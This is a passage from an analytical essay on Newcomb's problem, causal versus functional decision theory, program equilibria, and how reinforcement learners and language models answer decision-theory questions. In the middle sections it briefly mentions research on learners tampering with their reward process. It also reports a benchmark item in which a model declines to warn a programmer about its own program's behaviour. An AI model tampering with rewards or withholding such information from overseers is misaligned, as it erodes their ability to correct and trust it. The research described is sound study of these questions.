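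In the smoking story, arrows run from the gene to both smoking and cancer. With the invented statistics, the probability of cancer given that someone smokes is 46%. If you set smoking by hand, you delete the arrow from the gene to smoking, so the probability of cancer stays at 30%, the figure that causal theorists use. In Newcomb's problem, something about the chooser explains both the prediction and the act. Setting the act by hand breaks its link with the prediction, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

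The operator gives a different answer if you apply it further back. Suppose the chooser is a program, and the predictor has inspected its code:

| What you set by hand | Probability of the million if it one-boxes | Probability of the million if it two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The act | p | p |
| The program | 99% | 1% |

Setting the program leaves the arrow from program to prediction in place, so the prediction changes with the program. Both rows use the operator correctly. The first suits someone choosing an act, and the second suits a designer. Followers of FDT intervene on the output of the decision procedure, so they get the second row's answer even when choosing an act. The philosophers disagree about where a chooser should intervene, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

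Researchers learn the operator from problems where the act is the natural place to intervene, such as working out whether a drug cures people or merely goes to patients who would have recovered anyway. They may well treat a program's choices the same way. Related methods are already used to study AI systems. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which add decisions and goals to a causal graph, to find out when a learner would gain by interfering with the process that produces its rewards.

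*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes that philosophers adopt such tools too. It argues that decision theorists use causal diagrams as aids to thought without defining them properly, and that Joyce gives no formal argument when he says he is "convinced" the causal theory is right about Newcomb's problem. It recommends a system of structural equations, which express each variable as a function of its causes. Economists and social scientists have used the linear kind for almost a century. The equations would make everyone's assumptions explicit but wouldn't settle the disagreement, because Joyce could still write down the first row of the table and Yudkowsky the second.

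### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists have found that programs can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without giving up causal reasoning. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had in mind software that acts for its users, as eBay's bidding programs do. He used John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his setup, each player submits a program, and a computer runs the two together. One possible program, which we can call the matcher, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

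With the payoffs that Frank and colleagues used, you would earn these amounts:

| Your program | The other is a matcher | The other always defects | The other always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | $2 | $1 | $3 |
| Always defects | $1 | $1 | $3 |
| Always cooperates | $0 | $0 | $2 |

If both players submit the matcher, each gets $2. If you replace yours with any other program, the texts no longer match, the other program defects, and you get $1 at most. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two matchers form a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

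A causal theorist can accept all of this, because the other program reads your program's text and acts on it, so your choice of program causes it to cooperate or defect. She takes the other player's choice of program as given, but not what that program will do. If you were playing against a copy of yourself in a separate room, nothing you did would affect the other player. In the program game, the causal theorist can also use dominance, since the matcher never does worse in the table than the program that always defects, and sometimes does better. That wouldn't hold against every possible program, because somebody could submit one that cooperates only with programs that always defect.

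Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though, because, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out, any equilibrium of the original game survives if the players submit programs that ignore each other. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she could secure if everyone else tried to minimize her payoff, which is $1 in this game. In one equilibrium, therefore, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time, and they earn an average of $1 and $2.50. Programs that can read each other have more possible bargains, including unfair ones, and the theory doesn't predict which one they will reach.

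The matcher is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one player adds a harmless comment to the code, the texts differ and both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a MIRI workshop, replaces text matching with proofs about behaviour. The resulting program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will.

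Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The proof uses a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, by which a system that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". If there is a proof of X, each FairBot will find that the other cooperates and so will cooperate, which makes X true. The system can prove this conditional by examining the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X, and both programs cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different styles.

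In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) also looked for a program more robust than the matcher. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the simulated opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another until one cooperates outright, and the programs above it in the chain then cooperate too. If the probability is 5%, the chain has 20 links on average. Someone who submitted a program that always defects would earn an average of $1.10 against this one (0.05 × $3 + 0.95 × $1), instead of the $2 from cooperating.

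The idea of programs that condition their actions on each other's code predates the AI safety community's interest in it. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces it to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard. Computer scientists had their own reason to study the idea, since programs can read files, and they could explain why the programs cooperate without a new theory of rational choice.

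### What reinforcement learners do

Many programs learn how to choose. A value-based learner estimates the reward each action brings, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. Bell and colleagues worked out what happens when such a learner repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor that knows its policy.

If the learner one-boxes with probability q, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability q. A full box is worth 10 and the visible prize is worth 5, so the average rewards are:

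one-boxing: 10q

two-boxing: 10q + 5

the policy as a whole: q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

The last line shows that always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. But whatever q is, two-boxing has earned the learner 5 more than one-boxing. The learner therefore two-boxes more often, q falls, and both actions earn less than before. It can settle only on always two-boxing, which is the worst policy available.

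Bell and colleagues proved that this is an instance of a general rule. If a value-based learner keeps trying every action and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable in a sense close to Jeffrey's, meaning that each action the policy selects is the best one, given that the learner has that policy. A learner that stops experimenting can get stuck on one-boxing because it never observes what two-boxing would pay.

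Two-boxing doesn't make these learners causal decision theorists, because the same method can lead to either choice, depending on what the predictor can foresee. In this version of the problem, the predictor knows the odds on which the program acts but not how any particular draw will turn out. Once the policy is fixed, taking both boxes gives no evidence about what is inside, so an evidential theorist who knew the policy would also calculate that two-boxing yields 5 more. In the more familiar version, the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the chooser can't randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues mention in a footnote that the problem then becomes an ordinary learning task. With the usual sums of money, the learner would average about $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, and it would learn to take one.

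A ratifiable policy is sometimes also the best one. Bell and colleagues simulated a version of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo is less bad than dying in Damascus. The ratifiable policy there, which is also the best, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In tests with 20,000 runs or more at each setting, learners reliably found this policy as long as they reduced their random experimenting slowly enough. In some other games, learners of this kind never settle on a policy.

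Researchers could also build learners that score whole policies, and earlier work cited by Bell and colleagues found that these learners come to do what EDT recommends. Oesterheld (2019) showed that agents that seek the approval of an overseer who sets their rewards will, in some situations, follow the overseer's decision theory rather than their own.

Nobody taught these learners to two-box, and they face no pressure from colleagues, so a community can produce machines that two-box even if none of its members believes in two-boxing. Bell and colleagues regard the result as a fault and hope that future learners will detect and correct it.

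### What language models answer

Language models learn from human writing, including the dispute over Newcomb's problem. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about decision theory for these models. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a post from early 2026, the researchers found that models were more likely to one-box if they scored higher on the set's factual questions or on general tests of ability.

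Epoch AI describes the set, now called DTBench, as containing 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have a correct answer that supporters of any theory should accept, and guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for instance on whether to take one box. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and a second specialist checked every answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the questions with a correct answer right, so misunderstanding of the theories can't explain much of what the best models now say.

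Newer models mostly take one box. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 leading models on 64 Newcomb-like problems. Support for EDT averaged 84% across 5,760 responses, with the stories and payoffs varied. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy of themselves. An evidential theorist would behave the same way, and the finding counts against the idea that the models simply favour their own kind.

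The informal test in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* shows that a one-box answer may reveal little about the reasoning behind it. All seven models tested took one box. When the author cut the $1 million prize to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and two boxes are worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. EDT and FDT therefore now recommend two boxes, as CDT does in both versions. Grok calculated the same two figures as DeepSeek but still took one box, against the advice of all three theories. The author interprets this as a sign of principle, but Grok may just have been repeating the usual answer to Newcomb's problem.

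The models' answers look more like LessWrong's than like those of specialists, 73% of whom chose two boxes in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. A commenter on *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing*, which reported a similar test in 2025, noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", as LessWrong writers do and most philosophers don't. None of the models in that test mentioned FDT. More recently, when *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. Such unanimity is rare in any human group, and it would be surprising if the models had reached it without the influence of LessWrong's writing or text derived from it.

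Later training can also change a model's answers. The Kimi experiment trained a model called Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation gave each side 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. For each problem the model wrote 16 responses, and the training method scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced those that beat the group's average. If eight of the 16 cooperate, the cooperators average −0.07 and the defectors 1.07, so training strengthens defection, even though each response would get 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. Bell and colleagues found the same problem in a different kind of learner.

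After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked an open question unrelated to the games. On DTBench's questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. This before-and-after comparison, which the surveys of philosophers lack, shows that training can change answers about decision theory without any argument. It doesn't show that any developer's ordinary training has this effect, because the experiment used games chosen to make the effect easy to produce. If most models are under similar pressure, it hasn't been enough to make them two-box.

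One DTBench question mentions LessWrong's large majority for one-boxing and asks the model to take it into account. Kimi gave the CDT answer about 12% of the time before the training and 25% after. Even before the training, just over half of its CDT answers to this question included hostile remarks about LessWrong in their reasoning, such as calling it a "hive mind". Kimi had presumably learned these remarks along with the arguments.

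The link with ability is harder to interpret. One-boxers may take it as a sign that better reasoners reach the right view, much as two-boxers appeal to the specialists. But more capable models also tend to be newer, and they were trained on different text and in different ways. The questions are imperfect too. Cooper, who checked DTBench's answers, gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a program will behave more as CDT recommends, and the model is asked whether to warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no each time, which counts as a CDT answer, though someone could answer no for many reasons. We would learn more from training two otherwise identical models, one of them without the LessWrong material, and comparing their answers. Developers could do this, and at least Anthropic has shown interest in the subject. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes an evaluation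 of the model's decision theory.

### Which AI researchers

Language models' answers to questions about decision theory are better documented than the views of the people who build them. PhilPapers polled philosophers and LessWrong polled its readers regardless of profession, so neither survey shows what AI researchers believe. We can't infer their views from their methods either, because a researcher may define the optimal policy in a way that favours one-boxing, use a learning algorithm that ends up two-boxing, and never have heard of Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues remarked in 2021 that Newcomb-like problems had been largely absent from reinforcement learning research.

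Much of the AI research that discusses them comes from the AI safety community or its neighbours. MIRI hosted the work on FairBot. Bell and colleagues thank the organisers of an AI safety camp and a foundation where Oesterheld had worked, and DTBench belongs to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Citing these projects as independent support for one-boxing from AI research in general would count the AI safety community twice. Tennenholtz came to the subject from outside that community, and he got his programs to cooperate without having to take a side on Newcomb's problem.

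## The AI safety community's challenge and its reception by philosophers

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the AI safety community's best-known rival to causal decision theory (CDT), but few academic decision theorists seem to accept it. Philosophers and LessWrong writers have offered several explanations. We can check these more closely than most claims about academic fashion, because a referee published his report on the main FDT paper, and a leading journal later accepted another paper defending the theory.

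### From LessWrong to a philosophy journal

Yudkowsky called his first version of the theory timeless decision theory, and for a while he kept it to himself. Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, recalls that Yudkowsky dropped hints on the site to test other people's research ability. Staff at the institute that later became MIRI tried to reconstruct the idea, but none got very close until Dai posted his own proposal, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. Yudkowsky published his theory the following year.

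UDT recommends following the policy that looked best before you observed anything, where a policy is a plan that covers everything you might see. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and you can see the million, EDT and CDT recommend taking the thousand as well. UDT recommends leaving it, because people with that policy nearly always find the million and others almost never do.

In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT as an "entirely new" theory whose followers get more of what they want than followers of CDT or EDT. One of their examples is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is very good at predicting what people will do finds you dying in the desert. He will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him when you arrive. Once you are in town, CDT and EDT both advise you to keep your money. The driver predicts this and leaves their followers in the desert,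 but he rescues followers of FDT because he predicts that they will pay.

The paper also repeats Yudkowsky's argument that predictors differ from genes and lesions. Suppose a causal decision theorist can commit herself, before the prediction, to taking one box. She will do so, because the commitment makes the million much more likely. If she can commit herself, before the cancer spreads, to not smoking, she will refuse, because she would lose a pleasure and gain no protection. The two problems therefore differ in a way that matters by her own standards. A causal theorist can agree and still deny that someone who never had the chance to commit herself should act as if she had.

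A philosophy journal asked Schwarz to referee Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory after it had gone through one round of revision. He recommended letting them resubmit it with major changes, but the editors rejected it. Schwarz published most of his comments in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, which readers were discussing by January 2019. He doesn't normally do this, but Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia, and he wanted to explain why their theory was having trouble among academics.

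### What the referee objected to

Schwarz's most serious complaint was about the theory's central step, in which an FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the procedure as a mathematical function, so its output for a given input is as fixed as the sum of two numbers. The agent therefore has to suppose something mathematically impossible.

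Mathematicians reason from impossible assumptions when they prove things by contradiction. They suppose, for instance, that there is a largest prime number, and then derive an absurdity. But in ordinary logic everything follows from an impossibility. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then it is true that if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it is also true that the box would contain a million and, as Schwarz added, a round square.

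Yudkowsky and Soares need a way to suppose something impossible without implying everything, and they described finding one as an open problem. Schwarz doubted that such suppositions could obey the ordinary laws of probability. While you suppose that the function gives the wrong output, you presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic implies that the function doesn't give that output, so you are certain of the premises but not of what follows from them, which the laws of probability forbid. The representation theorem that Yudkowsky and Soares borrowed from Joyce assumes that those laws still hold under a supposition, so Schwarz thought they probably couldn't use it.

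He suggested an easier supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This could be true, because some possible agents do choose A. He didn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares had preferred an impossible one.

His other complaints were about scholarship. He said the paper didn't mention Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", both of which closely resemble FDT. The version that MIRI circulates names Gauthier, Spohn, Christopher Meacham and Gary Drescher in a sentence about similar ideas, but not Fisher. Schwarz may have read a different draft. In any case, he wanted an explanation of how FDT differs from these theories, which the list of names doesn't provide.

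Schwarz also found mistakes about the rival theories. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that if an agent is certain she will perform an act, EDT tells her to perform it. Schwarz guessed that they were assuming you can't calculate the value of an act with zero probability. Many theorists reject that assumption, and even if it were right, an act with no calculable value wouldn't thereby be worse than the alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares also claimed that CDT involves imagining something impossible, that your body does one thing while your decision procedure's output stays fixed at another. Schwarz replied that when Lewis, Joyce or Skyrms asks what would happen if you took one box, they imagine that you also decided to take one box.

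### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers do better. Schwarz answered with a case in which a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people threatens to ruin you unless you pay him $1, and you know that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz called this advice "insane", because you have already been threatened.

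A reader named James objected in 2022 that FDT would often pay. Suppose ruin would cost you $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay but also, by mistake, a fraction e of those who wouldn't. Then the two policies cost, on average:

paying: $1

refusing: e × $100,000

An FDT agent refuses to pay only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one in 100,000 of the people who wouldn't pay. Schwarz replied that such a blackmailer could exist, and that his argument needed only one possible case. He was right about that, although his case is more extreme than it sounds.

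In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against children, he might not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, while a causal theorist in his place stays childless and content. A defender of FDT on LessWrong objected that this comparison gives the causal theorist an easier problem, because her existence doesn't depend on her own theory. If every father followed the same theory as his child, the causal theorist would never be born.

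The disagreement about families is about which agents to compare. Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim of superiority to "fair" problems, whose outcomes depend only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem. As Schwarz pointed out, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair by this standard, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. The test favours FDT only if you already accept FDT's view of what depends on what. Schwarz conceded that his own test, which compares agents who face the same situation however they came to be in it, favours CDT in the same way, and that he couldn't prove his test was better.

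He also wrote that his disagreement with the theory was no reason to reject the paper, since published arguments rarely convince him. He thought the paper made a significant point but fell short in clarity, scholarship and argument. It could probably have been published, he thought, after a few more rounds of revision. He said it failed mainly because of its presentation, not because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

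### A paper that succeeded

In May 2020 *The Journal of Philosophy*, which accepts only a few percent of submissions, published a 30-page defence of FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In it, Levinstein and Soares (2020) tried to get around the deadlock over Newcomb's problem by finding cases that would count against each rival theory even for people who disagree about how many boxes to take. Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher, and Soares wrote the rejected paper with Yudkowsky.

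Their case against EDT involves a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. She sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. You receive the letter. If you pay, you can be confident that you have no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect whether you have termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would refuse lose $10,000 on average, while people who would pay lose $10,990, because they also send $1,000 whenever they have no termites. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

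Against CDT, they took up Ahmed's variant of Death in Damascus, where the cities are Damascus and Aleppo and you value your life at $1,000. For $1 you can buy a coin whose fall even Death can't predict, and let it choose the city. Let p be your probability that Death is in Damascus. CDT calculates:

U(stay in Damascus) = (1 − p) × $1,000

U(go to Aleppo) = p × $1,000

U(buy the coin) = 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499

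The first two figures add up to $1,000, so one of them is always at least $500, and an agent who follows CDT never buys the coin. Everyone who doesn't buy it dies, while half of those who buy it survive. Levinstein and Soares doubted that even committed causal theorists would turn the coin down in real life.

They also devised a case in which CDT must reject the option with the highest payoff. In this case, you can also climb Mount Olympus, which costs $1,001. If Death finds you there, you will talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you.

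| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. But Death will be wherever you are, so climbers get $500 and everyone else gets nothing. FDT and EDT therefore recommend climbing.

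These cases are ingenious but less neutral than Levinstein and Soares hoped. A two-boxer has already accepted that a dominated option can leave people richer when a predictor is involved, and she can say the same about Olympus. Schwarz had warned in his report that most causal theorists don't think such cases go against them, and he had published his own answer to one of Ahmed's cases.

The second paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, dealt with some of the criticisms of the first. A manuscript of it acknowledges Gauthier, Spohn and Meacham, states FDT in terms of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, and discusses Joyce's and Arntzenius's treatments of Death in Damascus at length. It admits that there is "as yet no full theory" of impossible suppositions, and that FDT needs one to succeed. The published abstract is also milder, changing the manuscript's "fatal counterexamples" to EDT and CDT to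 just "counterexamples".

Levinstein and Soares leave for later an account of when a prediction depends on your decision procedure, but they need one to explain two of their own examples. They write that Death's whereabouts depend on your procedure as long as his method is reliable, even if he only looks you up in an appointment book. But they also imagine a predictor who goes by eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes. They say this prediction doesn't depend on your procedure, and FDT takes both boxes. The eye-colour method is reliable too, so reliability alone can't explain why they treat the two cases differently.

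### The bomb and the calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019), another philosopher, explains that Carl Shulman had suggested a quick, informal way to find out why academic decision theorists and the AI safety community disagree. MacAskill counted himself among the academics, though he said he wasn't much of a decision theorist.

MacAskill observed that a predictor can do well without anything like a copy of your decision procedure. For example, she might know only that you are Scottish, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take two. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats that as a mere correlation, so it recommends taking two boxes. MacAskill thought most ways of predicting people would be like this, in which case FDT usually recommends two-boxing, the answer it was supposed to correct. He also argued that there is no sharp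 line between a gene that happens to correlate with your choice and a simple-minded agent who reads the gene and fills the box accordingly, so at some point between the two, a tiny physical difference must change FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one.

Even when the predictor simulates you, it may be unclear whether she runs the same procedure. MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. It computes a different function from ours if the sign means "negative" there too, but the same function in another notation if foreigners use the sign to mean "positive". Nothing inside the machine determines which description is correct. A reader of a later essay replied that we can call two machines the same for this purpose if knowing one's answer tells you the other's. That handles the calculators, but it brings back the problem of the Scots, whose nationality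 also tells you something about their answers.

MacAskill's best-known example has no such technicalities. You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you did.

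Under FDT, you should take Left and burn. Almost everyone with that policy finds no bomb and saves $100, so it is the better policy unless burning to death is worse for you than losing 100 trillion trillion dollars. Under both CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. MacAskill proposed as a minimum requirement that you should take the better option when you know exactly what each one will bring.

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied that whoever states a decision problem should also say how people come to be in it. The bomb story implies many other people who followed the same policy and saved their money, and Demski thought they should count. MacAskill objected that this approach ignores what you have learned. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but found that you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski answered that the best policy is to eat whichever you turn out to like,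 so updateless decision theory (UDT) also recommends hummus. Another reader asked what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb, she would have taken Left, so a real person who sees one must be facing a rare mistake, and under UDT that person should take Right. MacAskill's objection then applies only if the simulated person also saw a bomb.

Even after these repairs, an agent who follows UDT still burns in one version of the story. UDT's supporters judge the agent's plan by the probabilities before the case begins, while its critics judge the act by what the agent knows when choosing. Neither side has given the other a reason to switch, and Lewis found a similar standoff over the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument.

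MacAskill thought that causal decision theorists and the proponents of FDT were partly answering different questions. Causal theorists distinguish which act is rational from which policy is worth having. MacAskill read Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly looking for the best rule to live by, and so not really competing with Lewis. But they presented FDT as a rival theory of rational choice, and some of their supporters still do.

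### Why philosophers weren't persuaded

Schwarz is at least one exception to the complaint, made on LessWrong's reference page on CDT, that academics refuse to hear criticism from outside. He read the paper in detail, recommended giving it another chance, and kept answering readers on his blog for almost four years. In November 2022 one of them described three identical autopilots that steer a plane by majority vote. Schwarz turned this into a case with three human pilots who all have the same information. One pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which suggests that something has gone wrong and the plane should land early. CDT therefore seems to imply that every pilot should vote to land early, even on an ordinary flight. Schwarz called this "perplexing" and said the case would be fairly easy to set up in reality.

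The 2020 publication is even harder to reconcile with the idea that philosophers refused to listen. The same reference page includes the complaint that academics still recognise only two kinds of expected utility, but *The Journal of Philosophy* had printed a third. The manuscript blanks out references to earlier work on FDT, as journals often require to keep referees from knowing who wrote a paper. A referee who had heard of FDT could still have guessed who wrote this one, but the journal accepted it anyway.

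A weaker version of the complaint, that philosophers have mostly ignored FDT, is more plausible. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that academic decision theorists had said little about it in public, and the one exception he mentioned was a blog post. But philosophers also ignore most of what other philosophers write, so silence alone doesn't show prejudice against outsiders. We would learn more by checking who has cited *Cheating Death in Damascus* and what they said about it.

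Schwarz's explanation, that the first paper was unclear, fits later events better. If presentation was the obstacle, a more careful paper with the same central idea should have had a better chance, and one was accepted. But the second paper also had new examples, an academic co-author and different referees, and luck plays a large part at selective journals, so clarity may not explain the difference. Lack of clarity can also explain only why one journal rejected one paper, and the clearer paper doesn't seem to have won many converts.

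Dai offered a third diagnosis. Dai, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, suggested that MIRI had been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. Philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought reveals a host of new problems. One of Dai's examples concerns a large group of UDT followers with a few causal theorists hidden among them, who meet in pairs to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose 10% are causal theorists and the prizes are the $3, $2, $1 and $0 that Frank and colleagues used. The UDT followers cooperate, because most of their partners reason as they do:

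average for a UDT follower: 0.9 × $2 = $1.80

average for a causal theorist: 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $1 = $2.80

The UDT followers are right to cooperate by their own theory, since they would get only $1 each if they all defected. But the causal theorists earn more than they do, which is awkward for UDT because its supporters recommend it by pointing to its winnings. Dai also asked how people are supposed to use a theory that assumes they can inspect their own source code.

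Philosophers reward new puzzles, as Egan found, so Dai may be right about what would have interested them. But *Cheating Death in Damascus* presented FDT as a solution to the problems of both older theories and called CDT's account of dependence "hopelessly impoverished", and the journal still accepted it. Dai's approach remains untested, since nobody seems to have submitted the modest version to a journal.

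The manner of FDT's advocates may have affected its reception more than their framing did. In 2022 Schwarz told a defender of FDT, who had accused him of "very concerning" errors, that philosophers were also put off by the "hubris" with which people usually argue for the theory. Schwarz, an academic himself, was giving a social explanation, and it reflects poorly on academics, because a theory can be right even if its advocates are arrogant.

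The remaining explanation is that philosophers have examined FDT and found it wrong. MacAskill thinks so, and so does the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). The essay repeats the bomb and calculator objections and adds a dilemma. If FDT's supporters avoid impossible suppositions by asking what you would expect if you *learned* that your procedure recommends one box, their theory becomes a form of EDT. You should then take one box when the predictor checks for a gene that inclines people towards one box, and smokers should quit to avoid bad news about their genes. If FDT's supporters refuse to reason this way, they still rely on impossible suppositions and have no rules for handling them.

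FDT's incompleteness is the objection that should carry the most weight with an outsider. Schwarz admitted that he couldn't prove his verdict on blackmail to someone who didn't share it, whereas Levinstein and Soares, who defend FDT, agree that it lacks an account of dependence. They and their critics disagree about how much this matters. Bentham's Bulldog says that without such an account FDT gives no advice in any decision problem. That goes too far, because two copies of one program with the same input must give the same output, and what FDT recommends to them is clear. What it recommends when a predictor merely knows you well is much less clear.

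Supporters can reply that philosophers were more patient with CDT, which most of the field had accepted before Joyce supplied a theorem he thought it needed. Arbital adds that academic writers often treat the probabilities CDT needs about what an act would cause as "heaven-sent". These complaints are partly fair, but people had long practice with causal suppositions before anyone had a theory of them, and they can test many of them by experiment. They have no comparable practice in asking what else would be different if a sum had come out differently. Patience with CDT was therefore easier to justify, though it also helped that CDT gave most philosophers the answer they already wanted.

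Poor presentation explains why the first paper was rejected. The missing account of dependence, together with advice that most philosophers find incredible, is enough to explain why the second paper won few of them over despite being well placed. Neither outcome needs to be explained by a general refusal to listen, and the 2020 publication is evidence against such a refusal.

### The same questions for the challengers

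If we look for social causes of academics' loyalty to CDT, we should also look for social causes of the AI safety community's loyalty to FDT. Dai has done so himself. He thinks it was a fluke that decision theory, and UDT in particular, became a central concern of AI safety. He sees little interest in these theories where Yudkowsky has had little influence, such as among the leaders of AI companies and in academic decision theory. Someone who works on AI risk disagreed, predicting that anyone who thinks seriously about digital minds and simulations will arrive at similar ideas. Dai answered that the institute's staff had been thinking about such things, with hints from Yudkowsky, and had gone in several other directions.

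He is a rare example of someone who says when and why he changed his mind. Before he saw the hints, he had accepted what he took to be the academic view, that it is rational to take both boxes and to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He says he hadn't thought to question it. He went from deferring to the specialists to developing a rival theory under the influence of one writer he admired. He was not merely a follower, since he found arguments of his own along the way and now says he isn't sure that UDT is even on the right track. He also admits that he gained from a community that took his interests seriously.

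Gauthier, Fisher, Spohn and Meacham had all developed something like Yudkowsky's idea within academic philosophy, and Drescher was independently looking for a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. This is better evidence for the idea than its popularity on LessWrong, because these people weren't getting their views from one another on the same website. It also makes the contrast between the two communities more puzzling, since philosophers had met theories of this kind and left them on the margins, while the AI safety community adopted one as its standard view. The groups' different uses for a decision theory may partly explain this, and so may Yudkowsky's standing in one group and Lewis's in the other.

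As Shulman observed, LessWrong readers have mostly heard one side, and those it didn't appeal to could easily leave. But some of what they read is fair to the other side. On Arbital, Yudkowsky himself described a case like the smoking gene, in which a parasite makes people fond of petting cats, and wrote that CDT won wide acceptance because people agreed that it gave the more reasonable advice there. His account fits the texts of the 1970s and 1980s better than LessWrong's reference page does, which portrays the profession as closed-minded.

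Outside review came late. Dai's and Yudkowsky's early proposals appeared on LessWrong and through Yudkowsky's own institute, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as the product of "largely unpublished" discussion among collaborators. By the time Schwarz read the 2017 paper, FDT's supporters had been developing such ideas for about eight years. A referee in 2010 might have pointed them to the work of Fisher and Gauthier, or asked how to reason from impossible suppositions before so much else depended on the answer.

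The community does invite criticism, since MacAskill wrote his critique at Shulman's suggestion and showed Demski a draft. Its readers don't always welcome the result. In a list of later posts attached to MacAskill's critique, the essay by Bentham's Bulldog has a score of −13 on LessWrong and 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Votes reflect tone and quality as well as agreement, and the essay is rude in places. But another post, published nine days later, has a score of 61 on LessWrong. It recommends nearly everything FDT does but agrees with the academics that taking Left in the bomb case is irrational, and it says FDT's supporters have been studying which commitments to keep rather than which choices are rational. LessWrong readers will apparently accept a large concession from someone who shares their conclusions.

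### Who counts as an expert

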